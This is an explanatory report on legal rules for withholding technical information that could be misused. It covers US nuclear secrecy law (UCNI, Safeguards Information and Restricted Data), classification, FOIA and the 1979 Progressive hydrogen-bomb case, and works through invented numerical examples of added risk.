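# Rules for withholding technical information that could be misused, from nuclear plants to AI evaluations

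## What a withholding rule has to decide

Under a provision of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Energy may withhold certain unclassified nuclear information from the public only if its release could seriously harm public safety or national defence by "significantly increasing the likelihood" of illegal weapons production or of theft, diversion or sabotage. The provision does not define "significantly", so an official applying it must decide how large an increase is enough and what to measure it against. This report examines what such words require, in nuclear law and in other fields where people withhold technical information for fear of misuse.

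A withholding rule is a law, policy or custom that determines when someone must or may keep information from the public. Governments have such rules for reactor drawings and chemical accident reports, scientific journals for experiments on dangerous pathogens, and software companies for unfixed security flaws. Since 2019, AI developers have also withheld some models and parts of the tests they run on them. These are exceptions to a general habit of openness, which is also the legal default for government records in the United States. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, anyone may request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Summary of the Freedom of Information Act*. The Act does not cover Congress, the courts or state governments.

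The danger is usually called an "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. His catalogue includes film spoilers and embarrassing secrets, but two of his types matter more for technical information. A data hazard can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and an idea hazard can come from a general idea whose details a skilled person could work out alone, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Bostrom did not try to measure how common such harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He thought the best response is in many cases to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, since people may still invest too little in finding things out and sharing them, so a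 blueprint can be an information hazard and still be worth publishing.

Whoever writes a rule for deciding when a hazard justifies withholding information has to settle the following questions. If the text leaves one open, the official who applies the rule settles that question, often without noticing.

- Which harm counts?
- How probable must that harm be?
- How much must the disclosure add to the probability?
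- What is the baseline, meaning the situation without disclosure against which to measure the addition, and does it include what is already public?
- Does anyone weigh the benefit of publishing?
- Who decides, and how long does the decision last?

### Added risk, harm and benefit

Several of these questions fit into one comparison. Let p₁ be the chance of misuse over some period if someone publishes the information, and p₀ the chance if nobody does. The difference, p₁ − p₀, is the added risk, which some writers call marginal or counterfactual risk. Let H be the size of the harm and B the benefit of publishing over the same period, in the same units. Withholding makes sense when

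(p₁ − p₀) × H > B

B covers whatever the public would lose if the information were withheld. For example, neighbours of a chemical plant want to know what it stores, and researchers want results they can build on. If publication helps defenders more than attackers, the added risk is negative and there is no security case for withholding.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant's yearly risk of sabotage is 10 in 100,000, and that publishing its floor plan would raise it to 12 in 100,000. That is a relative increase of 20 per cent, which sounds large, but an absolute increase of 2 in 100,000, or one extra act of sabotage in 50,000 years of operation, which sounds small. An official could use either number to judge whether the increase is "significant", and so could reach opposite verdicts on the same floor plan without making a factual mistake.

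A withholding rule should weigh the public benefit of publishing against the absolute increase in expected harm. Suppose publishing a nuclear plant's floor plan raises the yearly risk of sabotage by 20 per cent, from 10 in 100,000 to 12 in 100,000. If sabotage would cost 5 billion dollars, publishing adds 100,000 dollars a year in expected harm, and the plant should publish if the benefit to the public is worth more than that. If sabotage would cost 500 billion dollars, the same rise in risk adds 10 million dollars a year. If the risk had started at 10 in 100 million, a 20 per cent rise would add only 100 dollars a year at the lower cost.

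Thinking in relative terms still has some value. An analyst who has planned security exercises may have a decent idea of how much work a floor plan would save an intruder, but much less idea of how many intruders are out there, and nobody knows the yearly chance that someone will sabotage a given plant. However, the ratio does not lead to a decision without at least a rough base rate. If we know only that the yearly risk lies somewhere between 1 and 100 in 100,000, a 20 per cent rise adds anything from 10,000 to 1 million dollars a year in expected losses in the 5-billion-dollar case.

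Small absolute numbers can mislead too, because rules cover many sites for many years. An added risk of 2 in 100,000 a year at one plant becomes roughly a 1 in 20 chance of an extra act of sabotage across 100 similar plants over 25 years. The benefits of publishing add up over the same plants and years, so the balance between risk and benefit stays the same. It is misleading to compare the yearly risk at one plant with the 25-year benefit for everyone, or the reverse.

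The simple version also treats the size of the harm as fixed, but disclosure can change it. One US rule, the Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005), allows for this. The committee coordinates mapping data across federal agencies, and its guidelines list the security harms of releasing a map as a significant increase in the likelihood of an attack, a significant decrease in its difficulty, or a significant increase in its damage. With harms H₁ and H₀ for the published and unpublished cases, the left side of the comparison becomes p₁H₁ − p₀H₀. In the invented example, suppose the floor plan attracts no extra saboteurs but shows the existing ones where to do twice the damage. The risk stays at 10 in 100,000, the cost rises from 5 to 10 billion dollars, and the added harm is 500,000 dollars a year, five times as much as before.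 Read literally, a test based only on likelihood, like the nuclear one, would miss all of this added harm.

### What is already public

The mapping guidelines are unusual in addressing nearly all the questions. The Committee issued them because agencies were using different criteria, and some had cut off access without assessing the risk or the public benefit. An agency first asks whether the data would help someone pick a target or plan an attack, then whether the sensitive information is unique to these data, and finally whether the harm to security from releasing them outweighs the benefits to society. The agency may restrict the data or remove the sensitive part only if all three answers are yes.

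The uniqueness step sets a baseline by having agencies check what is already available elsewhere. Taking police stations off an internet map, for example, achieves nothing, because anyone can find them in a telephone directory or by driving past. The Committee also told agencies to think about old records, since a facility built thirty years ago appears in thirty years of maps and images. It warned that security advisers may overestimate the risk from mapping data and are unlikely to consider how much an attacker could find elsewhere.

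That step eliminates almost all federal maps. According to Nextgov's *Feds map risks of GIS* (2004), the research organisation RAND reviewed 629 federal geographic datasets and judged fewer than 1 per cent, or six at most, to be both useful to attackers and unique. The National Academies' *Geospatial Data Governance Policies and Procedures* (2025) still presents the same decision tree to airports as a model. Most federal maps show things that other people can also see and map, but a new laboratory result is unique when researchers submit it, so RAND's proportion is unlikely to hold in biology.

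Repeating information that is already public can still help an adversary. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. An adversary faces a huge search over possible ways to do harm, and someone who points to an especially good one shortens the search, even if the information was already in a library. Withholding information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it, and the mapping Committee noted that blurring part of an aerial photograph may draw the eye to the blurred part. An agency that checks only whether the same facts are available elsewhere will miss both effects.

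A withholding rule also has to choose a baseline for measuring added risk, which matters whenever something has leaked. At the invented plant, a former contractor might already have posted a rough floor plan online, raising the yearly risk from 10 to 11.5 in 100,000. Publishing the official plan would raise it to 12 in 100,000, which is 0.5 more than the current risk but 2 more than if no floor plan had ever come out. The nuclear statute lets the Secretary consider the likelihood of misuse if the information had never been available. A decision about what to do next should use the current risk as its baseline, because withholding the official plan cannot undo the contractor's post.

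### Classified and controlled information

The best-known American withholding rule, the one for classified information, is much less explicit about added risk. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the current system, which has three levels. Officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to cause "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". At each level the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also belong to the government or be under its control, and fall into one of eight subject categories, including weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure.

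So the three levels measure H. They share the same probability threshold, a reasonable expectation, and no one has to estimate how much a disclosure would add to a risk that exists anyway. Likewise, a leak does not automatically declassify a secret, however many people have read it. Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard and that the separate items do not show.

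The order gives little weight to the benefit of publishing. It presumes that information which still meets the standard for classification needs protection, and only in exceptional cases may an agency head or senior official decide that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. That decision is discretionary, and the clause creates no right to have a court review it. The order favours openness more at the earlier stage, when officials decide whether to classify. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify must not do so, and one with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

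A second, much looser category covers sensitive information that is not classified. Agencies used to invent their own labels for this material, until the White House's *Executive Order 13556* (2010) replaced them with a single programme for "controlled unclassified information". Unlike classification, the programme does not grade information by the damage its release could cause. It covers information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy already requires agencies to protect or limit sharing of, whether for privacy, law enforcement, business secrecy or security. The programme is still in force. In a September notice, ISOO (2026), the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises both systems, told all agencies that they must run such a programme and attach to each item a date or event that ends the control.

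The controlled label governs how officials handle a document, but under the 2010 order it has no bearing on decisions to release the document under disclosure laws such as FOIA. Since amendments in 2016, an agency that wants to use a FOIA exemption must normally also "reasonably" foresee that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects, according to the FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard*. This is another probability threshold without a number.

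The systems differ most in who makes the final decision. If a requester sues under FOIA, the U.S. Code requires the judge to consider the matter afresh and the agency to justify withholding the documents, which the judge may read in private. Classification decisions stay largely inside the executive branch, with the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials authorized in writing. Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and the classification rules guard against this by barring officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Each decision needs an end date, normally no more than 10 years away and at most 25, though agency heads can exempt some material for longer, such as information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

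Members of the public can ask an agency to review a classified document and can appeal a refusal to a panel of senior officials. Only the President can overturn the panel's rulings. According to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026. More than half were there because an agency had missed its own deadline for answering.

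## Nuclear facilities and materials: information that is secret without being classified

Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act is the nuclear provision that leaves "significantly" undefined. The Department of Energy, which runs the plants that make and maintain American nuclear weapons, calls the information this section covers Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, or UCNI. Most of it concerns how those plants are designed and guarded. It is not classified, but people who pass it to outsiders without permission can face civil and criminal penalties.

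### Why Congress wanted the rule

According to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2007), a proposal to revise the regulation, Congress and the department began to worry in 1981 that terrorists or other criminals would attack the weapons programme. Terrorist violence was becoming more common and sophisticated, and the means to commit it, including published information, were easier to get. Much of the relevant information was classified, but "operational or legal reasons" prevented officials from classifying some of it. For example, a plant might have to share an alarm procedure with local police who hold no security clearances. In 1980 Congress had required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, to protect their security plans. In December 1981 it gave the Secretary of Energy a similar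 duty for government plants.

The department's first proposed regulation, in April 1983, defined nuclear material as "any material that the secretary determines to be nuclear material" and let the Secretary protect kinds of information it did not describe. In October, Physics Today's *DOE proposal to restrict nuclear information strongly opposed* reported protests from universities, librarians, state governments, a trade union and 18 Democratic members of Congress, who argued that Congress had meant to allow only "minimum restrictions". Gerald Lieberman, a vice provost at Stanford, thought the definition covered much of Stanford's teaching in physics, electrical engineering and materials science, and possibly its political science courses on arms control. The National Archives called it "bad policy" to protect a category that nobody had yet defined.

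Other critics feared losing access to specific information. South Carolina's health department had recently used data about the Savannah River weapons plant to document serious environmental damage. Nevada worried about radiation records that workers at the nuclear test site might need for claims against the government, and about information on high-level waste being transported through the state.

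Thomas Davies, a retired rear admiral and former arms control official, argued that secrecy could also weaken security. Some years earlier the New York Times had used FOIA to make the department disclose how much nuclear material commercial processing plants could not account for. Davies testified that the disclosure led to better control of the material. This is one witness's account, but if he is right, publishing the figures reduced the risk of theft.

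The department issued a narrower proposal in 1984. According to the Association of College & Research Libraries' *Washington Hotline*, the department promised not to retrieve documents already widely available in libraries and not to make libraries screen the unmarked documents they held. The department would also release the harmless parts of sensitive documents and let some people outside government see the rest if they had a "need to know".

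### The conditions for withholding

The current regulation has the same title and stands in the Code of Federal Regulations. Information is UCNI only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The government owns or controls it, or someone produced it by or for the government. A physicist's private calculations do not count.
2. It concerns atomic energy defence programmes. These include plants and equipment that are capable of weapons work but no longer do any.
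3. It falls into one of three subject areas: the design of facilities that produce or use nuclear material, security measures that protect those facilities or nuclear material in transit, and weapon designs that were once Restricted Data, the special class of nuclear secrets, and have since lost that status.
4. It passes the adverse effect test, which concerns what would happen if it got out.
5. No exemption applies.

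The facility definitions are based on plutonium and enriched uranium, which the law calls special nuclear material. In its 2007 proposal, the Department of Energy explained that the Pantex weapons plant counts because it uses such material, while the Kansas City Plant, which made electronic and mechanical parts, does not count. A waste repository does not count either, because storing material is not using it.

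The exemptions cover basic scientific information, radiation exposure data and other personal health information, the transport of low-level radioactive waste, and anything the NRC already protects. They address some of the 1983 complaints, since universities can teach basic physics and Nevada's workers can get their exposure records. But the waste exemption does not cover the high-level shipments that also worried Nevada.

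Officials must not use the UCNI label to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not qualify. The classification order contains similar bans. Both sets of bans concern motives, so an official can still withhold an embarrassing fact that qualifies on other grounds.

The Secretary, or someone the Secretary designates, decides which kinds of information meet the adverse effect test and records those decisions in guidance. Reviewing officials then compare individual documents with the guidance, and are not supposed to judge whether releasing a document would do harm. In its 2007 proposal, the department said that reviewers' most common error had been trying to apply the adverse effect test themselves. Reviewers must pass an exam on using the guidance, and pass it again at least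 every three years to keep the job.

Each quarter, the department's Office of Classification must also list any kind of information that has newly become UCNI, explaining how it meets the conditions and why the decision protects no more than necessary. Anyone can request a copy in writing. Congress required a quarterly report by statute in 1983 and repealed that requirement in 2013, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, so the duty now rests on the department's own regulation.

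### The adverse effect test

Information meets the test if its release "could reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect" on public health and safety or on the common defence and security by significantly increasing the likelihood of illegal weapons production or of theft, diversion or sabotage. Diversion means moving material out of its authorised use, as a dishonest employee might.

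The test therefore has two conditions. First, publication must make misuse significantly more probable, so p₁ − p₀ must be large enough to matter. Second, the extra misuse must have a significant effect on safety or defence, which roughly means that (p₁ − p₀) × H must be large enough to matter. Information that made it much easier to steal a weakly radioactive sample would meet the first condition but not the second.

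The opposite case is more troubling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a plutonium theft is 1 in 100,000, that publishing a document would add 1 in 10 million, and that a theft would cost a trillion dollars. Publication would then add 100,000 dollars a year in expected harm, which could easily exceed the document's value to the public. But it would raise the likelihood of theft by only 1 per cent, which few officials would call significant, so the test, read strictly, would require release. The test also leaves out the benefit of publishing, so it can protect information that the public badly needs.

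One commenter on the 2007 proposal wanted to delete the first "significant", arguing that information with a significant adverse effect could be classified anyway. The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008), the final version of the revised regulation, kept the word because the statute contains it. But expected damage to national security is already enough for the Confidential level, and it is hard to think of a significant adverse effect on the common defence that is not damage. If so, at least where defence is concerned, releasing UCNI would do harm comparable to releasing classified information, but UCNI has to reach people who cannot work under classification rules.

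### What counts as proof

"Could reasonably be expected" is a low standard of evidence. The Secretary needs a believable account of how publication would change what a thief or saboteur does, for instance by turning a plan that would have failed into one that might work. The Secretary does not have to show that anyone plans to misuse the information, that misuse is more likely than not, or that it has ever happened.

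Usefulness to an attacker is not enough reason to withhold information. F. Charles Gilbert, who defended the department's first proposal in 1983, blurred this point when he said that protected information "must reasonably be expected to provide assistance to a malefactor". A road map would provide such assistance, but anyone able to rob a weapons plant could find the plant without one.

The 2008 revision was loose in a similar way. It defined "exploitable security-related information" as information whose release could significantly increase the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage. That definition drops the required link to harm and weakens "could reasonably be expected to" to "could". The department explained that information outside its new definitions automatically fails the adverse effect test. Information inside them does not necessarily pass, and the full test remains in the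 regulation, but a busy official might apply only the shorter definition.

In practice, the proof is a written explanation, which the quarterly report must contain for each new kind of information. The regulation does not require data, a probability estimate or an outside opinion. To fine someone for releasing UCNI, the department must meet a higher standard and show that the violation more likely than not occurred (a "preponderance of the evidence").

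Agencies cite Section 148 to refuse FOIA requests under exemption 3, which covers information protected by another statute. ProPublica's database of such laws includes it as *42 USC 2168(a)(1)(C)*. Since 1983, a requester has been able to challenge the Secretary's determination in court under the ordinary FOIA procedure, which requires the department to justify withholding the information.

### If the information had never been available

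After a leak, the decision to withhold information can depend on the baseline used to judge the risk of misuse. Under Section 148, the Secretary is not limited to today's risk and "may consider" how likely the misuse would be if the information "were at no time available for dissemination".

Suppose an old report disclosed how long armed guards take to reach an alarm at a weapons plant, and a few copies survive. Without that disclosure, the yearly chance of theft would be 4 in 100,000. It is now 6 in 100,000, and it would rise to 6.3 in 100,000 if the department released the report again.

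| Baseline | p₀ (per 100,000 a year) | p₁ | Added risk | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's risk | 6 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 5% |
| Never available | 4 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 58% |

An official who considers a 20 per cent rise significant would release the report if the rise is measured from the first baseline and withhold it if measured from the second. In either case, withholding the report prevents only the 0.3.

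The never-available baseline has no advantage when leaked information is later lost, because today's risk then gives the same answer. In its 2007 proposal, the department gave the example of a report that it sent to a university library in 1960 and that nobody can now find there or anywhere else. The department held that it could protect its own copies of such a report. If the other copies are gone and nobody remembers what they contained, today's risk has fallen back to about 4, the same as the never-available baseline, and a new release would bring back most of the danger.

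A better argument for the clause is that it limits the risk from facts released piecemeal. Suppose each of 20 documents raises the risk by 5 per cent, and the threshold for withholding is a 20 per cent increase. An official who measures each increase from the risk at the time would release all 20, and the risk would end up more than two and a half times as high. An official who treats the documents as one body of information, and measures from what the risk would be if none of it had ever been available, would stop after three. But judging all 20 together at the start would give the same protection, without counting a past leak against a document that adds nothing to it.

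The clause is optional, so two Secretaries could lawfully reach opposite decisions on the same facts. The regulation's version of the adverse effect test leaves the clause out. Instead, a reviewer first checks whether the document is already widely available, for example in a public library or through an ordinary internet search. If it is, the Department of Energy cannot control it as UCNI. One commenter worried that a determined wrongdoer might ask a librarian to track down an old report. The department replied that a report anyone can find at a library, with or without help, is public.

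But this protects only the document. The regulation allows officials to control the same information when it appears in another document that is not widely available, so a reviewer may have to mark a new memo as UCNI for containing a fact that anyone can look up in a library. The marking can reduce risk only if the memo is more accurate than the library copy or confirms a doubtful claim.

### The minimum restrictions needed

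Section 148 also requires the Secretary to apply "the minimum restrictions needed" to protect public health and safety or the common defence and security. The regulation makes this a general rule for interpreting all its other parts. In practice this favours narrow withholding. For example, a department official handling a FOIA request can withhold just the portion of a document that contains UCNI.

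This duty limits how the department protects information, but does not require it to weigh protection against openness. If deleting one paragraph protects a plant as well as withholding the whole report, the department has to delete only that paragraph. The duty does not help the plant's neighbours if that paragraph is the one they most need to read. The rule accounts for the benefit of publishing mainly by exempting a few kinds of information in advance, such as exposure records.

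### Safeguards Information at commercial plants

Section 147, the 1980 law for commercial plants, protects what it calls Safeguards Information. The NRC enforces it on companies that hold or apply for its licences, so it covers private documents as well as government ones. In the U.S. Code, the two laws have nearly identical adverse effect tests but differ in other ways.

| | UCNI (section 148) | Safeguards Information (section 147) |
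|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | Department of Energy | NRC |
| What it covers | Government information on defence programmes | Licensees' detailed security and accounting measures, and the location of certain vital equipment |
| Misuse that counts | Illegal weapons production, theft, diversion, sabotage | Theft, diversion, sabotage |
| Never-available baseline | Optional | Not mentioned |
| Minimum restrictions | Required | Required |
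| Explanation owed | Quarterly report, under the regulation | Report to Congress on each new regulation or order |
| Shipments | Exempts transport of low-level waste | NRC may not withhold routes and quantities for high-level waste or spent fuel |

The report to Congress is the closest thing in either law to a requirement for proof. In it, the NRC has to identify the type of information withheld, justify its finding that disclosure would significantly increase the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage, and set out alternative rules to show that it chose the minimum restriction. The Defense Department has a similar power to withhold information about security measures for special nuclear material, under a section of the U.S. Code with the same "adverse effect" wording.

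Critics have accused the NRC, too, of stretching its category. In March 2005 the consumer group Public Citizen (2005) called on the agency to withdraw a proposed rule on Safeguards Information, which the group thought would expand the restricted material too far and perhaps illegally.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed making Safeguards Information easier to use. Under sections 73.22 and 73.23 of its regulations, licensees may store this information only on computers that are not connected to a network, and may discuss it remotely only over equipment the agency has approved. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule from June, the NRC conceded that it had historically expected people to treat this unclassified material "more like classified information". It called the present rules very restrictive and out of line with the threat, which comes from non-state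 attackers. The changes would allow commercial encryption that meets a federal standard, and would let people view the information on networked computers under security controls. The agency expects the changes to be especially helpful to companies that are designing security into new reactors.

As of September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. These changes affect how the information is handled. The NRC cannot rewrite the adverse effect test because it is in the statute.

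### Three facts about one plant

Suppose someone asks for three facts about a government plant that uses plutonium to make weapon parts: the size of its guard force, the time guards take to reach an alarm, and a general account of how inspectors check its security. The government controls all three, all three pertain to security measures at an eligible facility, and no exemption applies, so only the adverse effect test is left.

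The total number of guards on a plant's payroll would barely help an intruder, because it gives little indication of how many are on duty at any moment. A large total might deter intruders, but a small one could encourage them. If the department withheld the figure only for thinly guarded plants, the gaps in the published list would identify them, so the guidance has to treat all plants alike. It could reasonably allow a rough total for several plants together and protect the number on each shift.

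The arrival time is a much better candidate for withholding. Someone who knows it can judge whether an attempt has any chance, which is the kind of change in behaviour that the likelihood link requires, and the theft of plutonium easily satisfies the harm link. If the time is embarrassingly long, officials are not allowed to mark it for that reason, but they can mark it for security reasons, because knowing about a slow response would help an intruder. An outsider can't easily tell which reason they acted on. The minimum-restrictions duty suggests a compromise in which the department, once the plant has fixed the problem, announces that the response had fallen short of its standard but leaves out the times.

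The account of inspections should be released. It would describe who inspects, which published standards they use, and what happens to a plant that fails. Releasing it would probably not make an attack more likely, and if Davies was right about the value of disclosure, it could make one less likely, because outsiders could press a plant that keeps failing inspections to improve. The question of withholding the account would hardly arise for a commercial reactor, since section 147 covers only a licensee's "detailed" measures. If the account gave the date of an upcoming surprise exercise, an official could remove the date and release the rest.

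### Too many stamps

The clearest evidence of excessive marking comes from the Department of Energy. The old rules allowed employees to stamp a document "May Contain UCNI" until a reviewing official decided whether it did. In its 2007 proposal to revise the rules, the department reported that "a lack of understanding has led to widespread misuse of the stamp" and proposed to ban it, but did not say how many documents were involved. It described the whole revision as a way to prevent overly broad use of UCNI controls.

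The current Code of Federal Regulations requires anyone who thinks a document may contain UCNI to send it to a reviewer before finalising it, filing it or sending it outside the organisation. Documents that have to leave the organisation to reach a reviewer still get a temporary marking, "Protect as UCNI Pending Review". This ties the temporary marking to a review, which the old stamp evidently failed to do.

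The penalties still favour caution. The statute sets a civil fine of up to 100,000 dollars for each violation involving unauthorised dissemination, and the regulation defines dissemination to include negligent transfers, so an employee who carelessly sends out a sensitive document can be fined. The same provision sets no fine for marking a harmless document as UCNI, though the regulation forbids it.

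## The hydrogen bomb article of 1979: withholding what private people work out

UCNI covers only information that the government controls or that someone produced for it. In 1979 the US government went further and tried to stop a magazine from printing an article that a freelance writer with no security clearance had put together himself.

The writer, Howard Morland, wanted to show that the secrecy around nuclear weapons protected nobody. He read what was in print, toured weapons plants, interviewed people who knew the field, and worked out for himself roughly how a hydrogen bomb operates. At the end of February *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical accuracy of his draft. The department replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts so that the rest could appear. The magazine refused,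 and on 8 March the government sued.

Robert Warren, the federal judge who heard the case, blocked publication at once and, after a hearing on 26 March, extended the ban until trial. Warren (1979) wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that, as far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

### Secret from the moment someone works it out

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a special class of secrets called Restricted Data. The class covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified or removed from the class. The definition does not specify who must have produced the data, so, read literally, it makes a bomb design a government secret even if a physicist worked it out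 on their own. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Ordinary classified information, by contrast, must be under the government's control, and an official has to decide to classify it.

Restricted Data is a rule by category, which depends on what the information is about, while the adverse effect test for UCNI is a rule by effect, which depends on what would happen if the information got out. The difference matters most for information that nobody has assessed yet, which is free under a rule by effect until someone finds it dangerous, but secret under a rule by category until someone finds it safe. Secrecy by default has some appeal where one mistake could be disastrous, and it spares officials from estimating probabilities that nobody knows. But read literally, the third subject covers much of how an ordinary power station works, so officials have to keep declassifying harmless material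 to make the category tolerable.

The expected effects of a disclosure do matter when the government wants to punish or stop it. The government can do so only if the person disclosing Restricted Data has "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. An advantage to any foreign nation is enough, even if the United States loses nothing. Officials had twice told the editors that publication would have this effect, which made it hard for the editors to argue that they had no reason to believe it.

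### The test from the Pentagon Papers

American courts presume that a "prior restraint", a court order that stops speech before it happens, violates the First Amendment. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The justices did not agree on a single test. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, would have allowed a restraint only if disclosure would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people. In the hydrogen bomb case, Judge Warren used a test of "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm" and held that the government had met it.

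That is far more than "could reasonably be expected", the phrase in the UCNI and classification rules.

| | "Could reasonably be expected" | Stewart's test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | A believable account of how harm would follow | Near certainty |
| Cause | May run through other people's later choices | Direct |
| Timing | Any time | Immediate |
| Repair | Harm may be reversible | Irreparable |
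| Whom to persuade | An official | A judge who starts from the opposite presumption |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an article would raise the chance of another country building a hydrogen bomb within ten years from 20 to 25 per cent. An official could reasonably expect harm from that. A judge who read "surely" literally would have to allow publication, because the outcome would be the same either way 95 times in 100.

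Warren's findings fit the weaker standard better. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country also needs a large industry and many able scientists, but that it "could" help a medium-sized nation move faster. A few findings later, he wrote that publication "will" do direct and immediate damage. He also wrote of a "likelihood" of such damage, where Stewart had written "surely". To show that the harm was immediate, he compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime, since a nuclear war could now start without warning. But any war the article made more likely could not have started until another country had built the bomb, which takes years.

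The size of the possible harm seems to have decided the case. Warren called his reason the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, which later judges or voters could repair, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In the comparison between added risk and benefit, the harm H was enormous. Warren also put the benefit B close to zero, because he saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

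This is a better argument than the test he said he was applying. When H is that large, a small added risk is enough to justify cutting a few technical passages. But the same reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything about hydrogen bombs, so the case depends on whether the article added any risk. B was also not quite zero, because Morland was arguing that the secret was no longer secret, and the technical passages were his evidence.

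### Harmless facts, dangerous together

The magazine argued that any diligent person could find what Morland had found. The government replied that public facts, when combined, can pose a danger that none poses alone. Agencies already apply this idea to collections of their own unclassified documents, but here the government applied it to a private writer's synthesis.

The argument is sound as far as it goes. Suppose, in an invented example, that a design involves ten choices, and the public literature offers three plausible answers to each, only one of them right. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to combine those answers. An article that lists the right ten adds no new fact, but it saves the reader the whole search. The amount of work saved depends on whether the reader could have checked each choice separately. If so, the reader would have needed at most 20 tests, and the article saves far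 less.

Warren accepted the government's view. He wrote that an author needs expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant and to make the right guesses, and that the article would give readers the results. As an example of a blind alley, he cited a French team working on chain reactions in the late 1930s that overlooked a point that now seems elementary. Other physicists took about a year to notice. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, swore that the public literature did not contain the article's main concepts.

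One reply is that others can assemble whatever one outsider can. A government that wants a hydrogen bomb has more physicists, money and time than Morland had, so p₀ is high and publication adds little to it. Warren answered that only five countries had the bomb, about 26 years after the first American test. This is weak evidence that the information was scarce, because he had just explained that a country also needs the industry and the scientists, and many countries that had both did not want the bomb.

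His better answer was that time matters, because other countries might build a hydrogen bomb anyway, but later. This also limits the harm the government can claim to prevent. If an article moves a country's first hydrogen bomb from year 12 to year 10, the harm is the danger of that country having the bomb for two extra years, rather than the whole danger of it ever having one.

The compilation argument also has no natural limit, since any fact might be the missing piece of something. Lawyers call it the "mosaic theory". *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) cites critics who say officials have used it to hide controversial or embarrassing operations. An official who relies on it should at least have to say what the other pieces are and what they would reveal together.

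### Six months' delay

The Federation of American Scientists, whose members then included half of America's Nobel laureates, had urged both sides to settle out of court. It warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered to appoint a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge to mediate the dispute over the deletions, but the mediation never took place.

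In June the judge refused to lift the injunction, even though the defendants had discovered that the Los Alamos laboratory's library had left secret reports on the subject on its open shelves. Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, had been following the case and set out his own account of the design in a letter to a senator. A small Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government abandoned its case the next day. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's entry of 1 October, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), records only that the court dismissed the appeals. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

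Hansen was thus the second outsider to do what the magazine's lawyers had said outsiders could do, but he had an advantage over Morland. By then the public knew that an amateur had succeeded, and the government had in effect announced that Morland was right. Warren wrote in his published findings that the article was more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything in print, which gave the magazine the confirmation it had asked the department for in February. A quiet refusal to comment might have delayed the spread of the information longer than the lawsuit did.

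Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says that Warren's opinion still provides a precedent for decisions about classification. If so, the precedent is weak, because the opinion supports a preliminary order by a trial judge, no appeals court ruled on its merits, and it binds no other court.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government regularly uses another law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, to stop people from disclosing their own ideas. An American patent application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so a published patent is a set of instructions. The act extended to peacetime the government's wartime power to suppress such applications.

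The U.S. Code sets out two steps for keeping an invention secret when the government has no property interest in it. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publication "might" be detrimental to national security, defence agencies may inspect the application. If one of them concludes that publication "would be" detrimental, the Commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. If the government does have a property interest, an opinion that publication "might" be detrimental is enough to require secrecy.

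The test is loose apart from the words "would be", which sound stricter than "could reasonably be expected". The harm need not be significant, and nobody has to check what is already public or weigh the benefit of publishing. The agency's opinion settles the question, subject to an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Inventors can claim compensation, but a congressional committee in 1980 called that right "more illusory than real".

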